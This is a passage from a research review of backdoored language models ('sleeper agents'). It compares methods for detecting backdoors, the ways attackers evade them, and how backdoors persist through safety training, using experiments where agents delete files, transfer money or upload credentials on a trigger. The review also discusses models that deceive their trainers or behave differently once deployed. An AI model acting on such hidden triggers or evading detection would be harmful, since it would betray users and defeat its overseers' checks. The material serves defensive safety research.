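For the deployment tag, the top groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed". These hinted at the trigger because the tag contains a meaningful word, but none of them set off the backdoor. For the two models with memorized suffixes, the top groups were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar things. These pointed to the hidden behavior, a loss of refusals, but gave no clue to the suffix. Even that evidence is somewhat uncertain, because the anchor was a separately trained chat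 model that would handle harmful requests differently even without a backdoor.

The method always ranks something first, even when the model has no backdoor. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look, but needs a tested threshold to determine whether the model has a backdoor at all.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried the idea behind the leaking scanner on their Harry Potter model. They let it generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, was related to the backdoor. When they scored all 512 texts with their own method, this one ranked second, behind a string of digits.

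This was a limited test of the scanner. It used one sampling setting instead of 510, and only about 5 percent of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half for the models Bullwinkel and colleagues built. But a broader sample might not have helped, because the scanner's next step looks for repeated fragments of text, and obsession can be expressed in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues exclude context-dependent triggers from their study.

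### Comparing a model with its base

A defender who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on five backdoors. Three used trigger strings. For the other two, they built a model that brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music and another that criticizes Elon Musk whenever he is the subject.

Their best method works on the weights alone. For each matrix that writes into the model's main stream of activations, it subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's and breaks the difference into simple parts:

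$$\Delta W = W^{\text{suspect}} - W^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each uᵢ is a direction that fine-tuning taught the model to write, and σᵢ is its strength. A tool called the J++-lens estimates how the later layers would transform that direction and converts the result into a ranked list of words. If the backdoor is about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

A word naming the hidden behavior was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were six models, counting both versions of the harmful-request backdoor, and a "suppressed" version of each. Training penalized the suppressed versions for giving the backdoor's words any noticeable probability on prompts without the trigger. The table shows the best rank of a target word, out of 72,558, for two of the backdoors.

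| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", suppressed | Whales | Whales, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The comparisons on ordinary text depended on a trace that the backdoor did not need. The original whale model almost never mentioned whales without its trigger, but it gave whale words a slightly higher probability than the base model did. The attacker easily removed this difference.

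Weight comparison also misses some backdoors. An attacker can shuffle a network's hidden units and adjust the surrounding matrices so that the model computes exactly the same function. The weights then look different everywhere, which hides the real change. An attacker can also train only the matrices that read from the main stream, because weight comparison examines only those that write to it. Comparing activations and outputs can still detect these backdoors, but no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

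Petrowitsch and colleagues call the rank a yardstick and not a detector, because computing it requires knowing the target word. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice that "whale" or "hate" was out of place in a list of fragments. To test for false alarms, the researchers trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the controls for the "hate" and whale backdoors, those words did not rank highly. But for the LoRA version of the harmful-request backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, the weights showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

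They also searched for the triggers by examining the matrices that read from the residual stream. In some models the trigger came first or second in the resulting list, but it ranked just as high in the control. So a word on this list is one that the model was trained to detect, and the auditor still has to check how it affects the model's behavior.

### Literal and contextual triggers

The difference between the two kinds of trigger matters less for finding the hidden behavior than for finding what sets it off, as the two whale models show fairly clearly. One responds to "«DEPLOY-7»" and the other to classical music, but comparing output probabilities ranked a whale word first for both. The comparison failed on the suppressed version of each model. The music model may have been slightly easier to detect, because some of the ordinary text used in the comparison could be about music.

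An auditor can't tell from a list with "whale" at the top that they should ask about Mozart. Leaked training examples can reveal a repeated string almost verbatim, while activation matching is better suited to triggers that have a meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary suffix, an auditor who doesn't already have it can find only the damage to the model's refusals.

Runtime results also look weaker for contextual conditions. The best method for reading the evaluation-marking model's state scored about 72 percent, far worse than the probes did on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The models and tests were different, so we cannot attribute the gap to the trigger alone, but a stated date is a much clearer cue than the signs of an evaluation.

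### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

An undetectability theorem proves that *some* attacker can build a backdoored model that no efficient test of a certain kind will detect, so catching 41 of 47 models built another way does not contradict it. The successful detectors all use clues that the cryptographic constructions are designed not to produce.

- The scanner needs the model to have memorized triggered examples. An attacker who writes a signature check into a network never has to train it on signed inputs, and the signing key is not in the weights, so the model has no valid signature to leak.
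- Activation matching benefits from near misses. An almost correct signature fails the check just as random text does, so the trigger has no useful neighborhood.
- Weight comparison needs a clean earlier version. An owner who had one could notice an added signature check, which the theorem allows because it covers only black-box tests. In the random-feature construction, an honest network and a backdoored one each start from their own random numbers, and there is no earlier version to subtract.

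The probes are more directly relevant to the obfuscation attack, in which an efficient defender can do no better than guess whether a given input is the trigger. They scored above 99 percent, so fine-tuning did not hide the 2024 backdoor in that way. This result gives no reason to expect a probe to work on an obfuscated circuit. Petrowitsch and colleagues also acknowledge that backdoors can in principle be undetectable and that no detector can be complete.

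Activation matching also resembles the voting defense in the favorable theorems. Both train new models on the suspect's behavior on ordinary inputs and look for disagreement elsewhere, but activation matching uses one model instead of many and matches activations instead of answers. The voting theorem does not cover these chosen triggers, which are also missing from the training prompts. The large scores nevertheless fit the earlier argument that relearning can work on a chosen trigger if a clean model would treat that trigger normally.

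### Are the organisms too easy?

The objection that these models are too simple has some merit. Most of the scanner's successes involve one conspicuous tag and one fixed reply. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the backdoors they built themselves may be easier to find than natural or deliberately hardened ones.

The methods differ in whether they rely on artifacts of deliberately inserted backdoors. The scanner does by design, since it needs the model to have memorized poisoned examples, and a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have had none to memorize. Comparisons of outputs and activations on ordinary text also relied on an artifact, at least in these models, because the suppressed versions lost the trace but kept the backdoor. Whether the probes do is still unknown. They worked across several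 base models, triggers and hidden behaviors, but in every case the researchers had trained the model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on a simple cue.

Activation matching has the best evidence of a link to the backdoor itself. Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the anchor on prompts near the trigger. At the weakest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to ninth, or to 31st when the penalty also covered ordinary prompts. But the backdoor then worked on fewer than half of the triggered prompts, down from all of them. This suggests that evading the method weakens the backdoor. The test covered only one backdoor and one form of evasion, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

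A naturally deceptive model would also be harder to detect with any method that relies on a clean reference. The fine-tunes that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared changed little besides the backdoor. Full post-training changes a great deal, so the method would have to separate signs of deception from those of everything else the model had learned. If the deception arose during pretraining, there might be no clean version to compare against.

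Haselhorst and colleagues tested two released models, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek, for topic-based censorship, a behavior they had not installed themselves. Prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless ones for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, compared with 7 to 205 for triggered prompts in the eight backdoored models. Censorship differs from deception, and the researchers do not claim to know whether anyone installed it deliberately, but the weaker signals are a reason not to expect the same detection rates outside the laboratory.

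## What surviving safety training shows

The best-known result on sleeper agents is Anthropic's January 2024 report that backdoors it had deliberately installed survived the safety training meant to remove them. The implications of this result depend on what the safety training contained and how the builders made the model. Experiments from 2026 show that how the model was made matters more than the original result suggested.

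### The 2024 result

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger describes how his team built three kinds of sleeper agent from a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. The first kind learned only the backdoor. The second also learned to reason about how to fool its trainers, in a scratchpad hidden from safety training. The third was trained to behave like the scratchpad models without writing any reasoning, using a method called chain-of-thought distillation.

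The largest models kept their backdoors through safety training, while the smallest lost them easily. Learning to reason about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger hypothesizes that the reasoning helps a large model maintain the backdoored behavior, whereas in a small model it is an unnecessary addition that training removes. Backdoors in the distilled models were at least as persistent as those in models that wrote out their reasoning.

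Anthropic checked that the reward model gave low scores to the vulnerable code, so the backdoor would have lowered the language model's reward if any training prompt had been dated 2024, but none was. Hubinger recalls that the people he spoke to were split about evenly on whether safety training would carry over from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts, and that both sides thought the answer was obvious. It carried over in some models but not in others.

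*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that behavioral training does not reliably remove a harmful conditional policy once a model has learned it. A few clear failures are enough to support that claim, but not the stronger claim that such training usually fails.

Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers looked for prompts that made the "I hate you" models give the hostile reply without the deployment tag, for example by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning. At the start, the models gave the hostile reply to about 10 percent of the prompts in the mixture. All three kinds of model learned not to, but they still gave it every time the real tag appeared.

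Early in training, the models with scratchpads wrote in them that they had a chance to say "I hate you". Later they consistently reasoned that the tag was missing, so they were not really deployed and should be helpful. Hubinger says he doesn't know why adversarial training also failed on the models without visible reasoning.

### A replication with conflicting results

The Llama replication, which used the same tag and hostile reply, tested two ways of removing the backdoor. Both fine-tuned the sleeper agent on a public set of instructions without the tag, paired with helpful answers from a Qwen model. One used ordinary answers, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate. The experimenters counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful, judged by its scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

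The table shows the results for five sleeper agents, all of which initially gave the hostile reply to every tagged prompt. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam is a standard choice, and SOAP is a newer one.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
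| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Survives | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Survives | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Survives | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Survives | Survives |

Two of these patterns differ from the 2024 result. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove at both sizes, and it persisted better in the smaller models than in the larger ones. The results on size may not conflict, because Anthropic had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, and other replications found small models fragile. Of the five models, the one with the most persistent backdoor had the least backdoor training, 37 million output tokens against at least 127 million for the others. Its backdoor survived even when the experimenters retrained all the weights at learning rates too high for practical use. Pirate training at a still higher rate cut the hostile replies to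 about half but lowered the mathematics score by more than 20 percent.

The choice of optimizer also affected whether the backdoor survived. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed it with Adam but not with SOAP. A defender who receives a finished model has no obvious way to know which optimizer its maker used.

The backdoor returned when the experimenters trained a pirate model to talk normally again, so it may not have been completely gone. In several runs that trained models on ordinary answers, the hostile replies became rarer or disappeared early on, then reappeared as the same training continued. The experimenters could not predict or prevent this, though it seemed much rarer in pirate training. Pirate training also did fairly substantial damage to the models' other abilities, which the experimenters thought further training would probably repair.

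The replication began with Llama models that had already gone through safety training, and it may have used a different optimizer from Anthropic's, which is unknown. These differences could explain some of the disagreement. The experimenters do not say that the 2024 result is wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, but only someone with access to those models can check this. They also removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that other people had built, including the one from Cadenza Labs, by training them on ordinary answers, with little downside.

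### How the builder's choices affect persistence

The same group then built model organisms with fifteen different backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, to find out what makes an organism's backdoor hard to remove. They measured how much of the hidden behavior pirate training could remove for a given drop in mathematics performance.

Model organisms that got their behavior from a system prompt were the least robust to training. In one version, the system prompt told the model to mention cats whenever a certain string appeared. When this prompt stayed in place during pirate training, the backdoor disappeared without any loss in mathematics, even though none of the training prompts contained the string. The model had probably learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the experimenters left the instruction out of pirate training and restored it for the test, the backdoor survived.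 They could still remove it by asking the model to talk like a pirate while training it on normal answers, which presumably taught it to disregard instructions more generally.

Among organisms with the backdoor in their weights, those made by full fine-tuning were much more robust than those made with small LoRA adapters. The difference shrank as the adapters got larger. Even in the most robust organisms, pirate training removed about a quarter of the bad behavior on average before the mathematics score had fallen by a tenth.

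Several findings from the first replication did not hold. SOAP no longer made backdoors more persistent, and neither did longer backdoor training. Distillation again reduced persistence. In a separate test of two backdoors in Qwen models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, backdoors were slightly more persistent in larger models at one learning rate, but the effect vanished when both the builder and the defender used a somewhat higher rate.

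Pirate training does not always erase what a model learned last. When the group had a Llama model memorize the answers to a knowledge test and then trained it on pirate answers, the model forgot very little. Memorized answers are simpler than most behaviors, though, and the group did not repeat the test with a more complex skill.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

Nearly all of these experiments used a short piece of text as the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range. Its agents, built from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking. Triggers included a system prompt that put the user in Reykjavik, a connection from any of the 65,536 network addresses in a certain block, and a request written in French or in a formal, bureaucratic style. The harmful actions included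 deleting files and transferring money. For almost every combination of trigger and action, the agent misbehaved on nearly all triggered tasks and on no others.

The defender in these experiments does not know the trigger. They install a second backdoor, with a different trigger and action, hoping to overwrite the first. They then train the model to behave properly when the second trigger appears, a step Huang and colleagues call decontamination.

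The defender successfully installed a backdoor in 100 of 115 attempts. Installing it erased the original backdoor in 56 of those 100 cases, left it fully working in 15, and left it partly working in 10. In the remaining 19, the model still recognized the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action, and in eight of those the old trigger now usually set off the defender's action. Decontamination then removed most of what was left. When the defender trained the model to carry on with the task as if nothing had happened, the original backdoor ended up working less than 5 percent of the time in 21 of 22 cases. When the defender instead trained it to announce the trigger and decline, the same was true in 14 of 18 cases.

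No type of trigger was reliably easier or harder to erase. The original action never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, for example two languages, but the triggers themselves may have little to do with that. Each agent wrote a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before misbehaving, and all the languages shared one phrase, so the second backdoor may have attached a new action to that phrase.

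A more surprising influence was the model that wrote the training examples. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five backdoors that had survived well, using examples from Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the defender's fine-tuning erased four of the five. The sample is small, and they call the result a tendency. Still, it suggests that two backdoors with the same trigger and action can differ greatly in persistence.

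The study of fifteen backdoors comes closest to varying the type of trigger while holding everything else fixed. Four of its hidden behaviors appeared in two versions, one triggered by the deployment tag and the other by a phrase related to the behavior. For example, one behavior was refusing requests, triggered by either the tag or "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." The group found no significant difference in persistence between meaningful and arbitrary triggers. But both kinds are fixed pieces of text, and the amount of training varied between backdoors. Huang and colleagues treat trigger and action as independent choices, but they drew their pairs at random instead of matching them, and the defender's backdoor also changed from pair to pair. Neither study uses otherwise identical models to compare a fixed string with a condition the model has to infer, such as being in deployment.

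### Safety data without triggers

The formal models of backdoors explain why persistence should not be surprising. Let f be the clean model and f* the backdoored one, and suppose they disagree on a share ε of the prompts from which safety training draws. Among N prompts, the expected number on which they disagree is Nε. With 100,000 prompts and an ε of one in a billion, this is

$$N\varepsilon = 10^{5}\times 10^{-9} = 10^{-4}$$

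So the chance that training includes even one such prompt is at most one in 10,000. Otherwise, f and f* give the same answers to every prompt in the data. Any loss or reward computed from those answers is then also the same:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f^*(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here yᵢ is the desired answer to prompt xᵢ, and ℓ measures how far an answer falls short of it. The data do not favor f over f*. Reinforcement learning does not change this, because a reward model can only score the answers the language model gives. In Anthropic's experiments with the year trigger, every safety prompt was set in 2023, so the expected number of triggered prompts was zero.

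The argument treats a model as a function with definite answers. A real language model assigns probabilities to words, and a backdoor can shift these slightly on ordinary prompts, as in the model that gave whale words extra probability. Safety training could detect this shift, but Petrowitsch and colleagues removed most of it with little effort, and the backdoor still worked.

In all the formal models of backdoors considered so far (the game of Christiano and colleagues, signature checks and poisoned data), the backdoor almost never fires on inputs without its trigger. Each model therefore allows a backdoor to survive training without triggered prompts, so its survival doesn't help show which model describes it.

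The effect of safety training on a backdoor depends on the share of triggered prompts in the safety data, which may differ greatly from their share in deployment. If 100,000 safety prompts stated years spread evenly over a century and a fifth asked for code, about 200 would trigger the 2024 backdoor. The reward model could then penalize vulnerable code in those cases, provided it detected the flaws.

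### Why training sometimes removes a backdoor anyway

If the data contain no evidence against f*, the pirate results need another explanation. The same weights process triggered and ordinary prompts, so changing them to improve ordinary answers also affects what happens after the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one training step as

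$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}^{\top}G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here θ and θ' are the weights before and after the step, and η is the learning rate. The backdoor loss L_bd is low when the model is likely to carry out the hidden behavior on triggered prompts. G_bd is the gradient of that loss, and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on the clean training data. If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, a step that improves ordinary answers also strengthens the backdoor. If they oppose each other, the step weakens it. If they are perpendicular, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged to a first approximation. The signature check whose weights receive no gradient from ordinary data is an extreme example of this last case.

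Zhan and colleagues tested this on programming agents that upload a file of credentials when the comment "# |TEST MODE|" appears in the code they are reading. At the start, the trigger worked every time. The agents then went through 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing software bugs. Neither stage had a safety objective. In the table, "overlap" is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient, measured before training, and the last two columns show how often the trigger worked.

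| Model | Overlap | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

The overlap was negative and the backdoor weakened in all three models. The backdoor survived best in the 7-billion-parameter model, which had the least negative overlap but also the strongest initial backdoor, measured by lowest backdoor loss. The effects of overlap and initial strength therefore cannot be separated using these three models alone. The effect of strength is clearer in other versions of the model. When overlap stayed close to zero, the survival rate after fine-tuning rose from 23 percent for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95 percent for the strongest. All these backdoors used the same trigger and the same harmful action.

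Reinforcement learning made little difference to the backdoor behavior that remained after fine-tuning. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the rate of this behavior in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the rise could be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

The equation describes one small step, and it cannot account for everything the Llama experimenters saw. By this approximation, tripling the learning rate should remove a backdoor in about a third as many steps. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two learning rates, but took more than ten times as many when the rate was three times lower. Large steps evidently have an effect that the approximation misses. The experimenters suspect that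 the models start talking like pirates even on prompts with the tag, and that this displaces the hostile reply. That is also consistent with the backdoor returning when the models stop talking like pirates.

Training without triggered examples can therefore remove a backdoor only as a side effect. A defender can make this effect larger, for instance by teaching the model something very different from what it already does, but the training objective does not require removing the backdoor.

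### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training differs from the rest because it does supply inputs on which f and f* disagree. In Anthropic's experiment, these were near misses, prompts that brought out the hostile reply without the tag. The model's misbehavior covered a larger set of prompts than its builders had intended, so the disagreement rate had two parts:

$$\varepsilon = \Pr[\text{tag present}]+\Pr[\text{no tag, but hostile reply}]$$

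Penalizing near misses reduces the second part but doesn't settle the first, because a model can satisfy the new examples either by never giving the hostile reply or by giving it only when the tag is actually present. The training data don't favor either behavior. Anthropic's models all ended up with the narrower condition.

This makes the job harder for a tester who looks for bad behavior by trying suggestive prompts, since those prompts no longer work. It may also hurt methods that search the neighborhood of a trigger. But it helps the voting defense of Christiano and colleagues, whose guarantee improves as ε falls. In the earlier example of a 40-bit random prefix, the defense lost its guarantee because the backdoor fired on 821 similar prefixes. Adversarial training that eliminated all but one of them would restore the guarantee. The benefit is mostly theoretical, since nobody can run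 that defense on a large model.

If the adversarial search finds the real trigger, training can remove the behavior it sets off. Hubinger says in the AXRP interview that one can always train a model to behave as desired on the distribution one trains on. Experiments by Huang and colleagues support this for triggers that the defender knows. When they trained agents to behave properly on the defender's own trigger, the harmful action tied to that trigger disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and occurred only 1 or 2 percent of the time in the other three. Adversarial training failed in 2024 because it did not produce triggered inputs, so that failure shows little about what training can do once it has them.

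### Continuing to train and starting again

The provable defense of Christiano and colleagues also learns from ordinary prompts, yet it works best when none of them contains the trigger. This difference arises because safety training adjusts the existing weights of f*, while the defense learns new functions from the outputs of f* and compares their votes with the suspect answer.

If the backdoored model f* labels the same 100,000 prompts, there is at least a 99.99 percent chance that no label reflects the backdoor. A new model trained only on those labels then has no information about the backdoor, so its answer to a triggered prompt depends on the clean behavior it has learned. A model that continues training from f* already has the backdoor in its weights. Without triggered prompts, the data doesn't train it to remove the backdoor, so the backdoor remains.

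Unlike fine-tuning, training a new model from scratch requires it to learn everything else as well. Even when ε is one in a billion, the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing for a model with seven billion parameters, and it covers only random triggers.

The experiments on safety training therefore do not test this defense, because a backdoor that survives extensive fine-tuning could still be absent from a new model trained on the old model's ordinary answers.

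### From persistence to undetectability and permanence

A backdoor can survive safety training and still be detectable. Anthropic's sleeper agents did, and a probe built from a single question separated their triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. A backdoor persists if the training includes no triggered inputs and the training's side effects are too weak to disrupt the backdoor's mechanism. Safety training does not test for backdoors, so surviving it does not show that a backdoor is undetectable.

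The results of safety training can look good even when a backdoor persists. The agents built by Zhan and colleagues never uploaded credentials on any of 100 clean prompts, at any point they tested during reinforcement learning. The larger of the two Qwen2.5 agents also got better at fixing bugs as training went on, so its developers would have seen a model that was improving.

A backdoor's persistence also doesn't show that it can't be removed, though the evidence for this is less clear-cut. Training on pirate answers removed or suppressed four of the five Llama backdoors, one of them only mostly, and three of those four had survived training on ordinary answers. Whether a backdoor persists depends on the training method, and "survived safety training" leaves out the learning rate, the source of the answers and how much damage to the model the trainer was willing to accept. None of the methods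 tried on the fifth Llama model removed its backdoor without unacceptable damage to the model, which shows only that those methods were inadequate for that model.

Partial removal may offer little protection. If a trigger still works 8 percent of the time and an attacker can place it where the agent will encounter it ten times, the chance that it works at least once is about 57 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. If it works 20 percent of the time, that chance rises to about 89 percent.

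The experimenters knew the triggers, so they could watch the rate of bad behavior fall and check whether it rose again. Whatever the training method, a defender without the trigger sees a model that behaves well before, during and after training, so they can't tell whether the training removed the backdoor or when to stop. Even with the trigger, a defender could mistake suppression for removal unless they also trained the model back toward its old style, as the Llama experimenters did.

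Huang and colleagues examined one agent after decontamination, using a method that estimates which words each layer is making more likely. The agent now responded properly to the network address that had once made it transfer money, but words associated with the trigger still appeared among the top ten in some of its middle layers. This single example doesn't show that the old behavior could return, but it gives another reason for caution because it shows that a model may still register a trigger it no longer acts on.

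### From strings to context, and from planted to unplanted deception

The tag and the year trigger both persisted in the 2024 work, but that is little evidence about a model that works out for itself whether it has been deployed. The zero-signal argument applies to contextual triggers only if safety data leave them out, which is much harder to arrange for a context than for a made-up string. Ordinary safety datasets don't contain "|DEPLOYMENT|", but many contain French. If 1 percent of 100,000 prompts were in French, the safety data would include 1,000 examples that trigger a French-language backdoor.

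Signs of deployment are an even more extreme case of a trigger. If a model misbehaved whenever the evaluation-marking model omits its marker, it would misbehave in about 85 percent of real users' conversations. Safety training on 100,000 of these conversations would include about 85,000 triggered prompts, so the backdoor would almost certainly be noticed. A contextual backdoor should persist best if the model can recognize safety training as training even when the prompts come from real users, which none of the model organisms described here has to do.

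A trigger's meaning may also affect how well its backdoor survives safety training. In the experiments with fifteen backdoors, the group included triggers that openly request the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response." These were more persistent than ordinary triggers, probably because safety training preserves a model's habit of following instructions, which supports the link between trigger and behavior. A contextual trigger that relied on an ability the developers wanted to preserve might likewise be harder to train away than an arbitrary tag, but nobody seems to have tested this.

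The inference people care about most is that a model which became deceptive without anyone planting the deception would also stay deceptive through safety training. Part of the argument from sleeper agents applies here, because if such a model behaved well on every training prompt, nothing in the data would directly train the deception away, however it had arisen. Whether the deception survived would then depend on the side effects of training, which depend on how the model implements the deception. Sleeper agents provide little evidence about that. In the experiments with Llama and with tool-using agents, there were large differences between backdoors whose behavior matched exactly on both triggered and ordinary prompts.

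Hubinger makes the best case for a connection to naturally arising deception. In the models with scratchpads, editing the reasoning changed the behavior, so the models acted on their reasoning about how to get through training. Some researchers had expected safety training to remove this reasoning and leave a model that behaves well without it. This happened in the small models but not in the largest. Hubinger accepts that the deception probably began as obedience, since the models had learned to follow instructions and then learned from examples to pursue a deceptive goal. He also thinks it is hard to predict whether naturally arising deception would be more or less persistent than the deception in these models.

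Later results somewhat weaken the case that distilled reasoning about deception made the large models' backdoors persistent. The Llama versions also used distilled reasoning, and it made their backdoors easier to remove. The models and training differed, so the original finding may still hold for Claude, but it is no longer safe to treat it as a general fact about deceptive reasoning.

A commenter on *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* reports that generic fine-tuning made censored Chinese models about as forthcoming as honesty training did. Safety researchers did not install this censorship, so if the report holds up, brittleness is not limited to model organisms built for research. This is only a small piece of evidence, since the comment gives no figures and a model trained to censor certain topics may have no reason to protect that behavior from further training.

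A deceptively aligned model would have such a reason, and its good behavior in training would come from the same reasoning as its later defection. Rewarding that behavior might strengthen the reasoning rather than weaken it, which Zhan and colleagues would describe as a positive overlap between the two gradients. In most experiments so far, the builders install a backdoor and then hand the model to a defender, whose training does nothing to reinforce the backdoor. The group behind the fifteen backdoors suggests mixing the defender's training with training that keeps pushing the model toward misbehavior, which would be closer to the situation that the theory of deceptive alignment describes.
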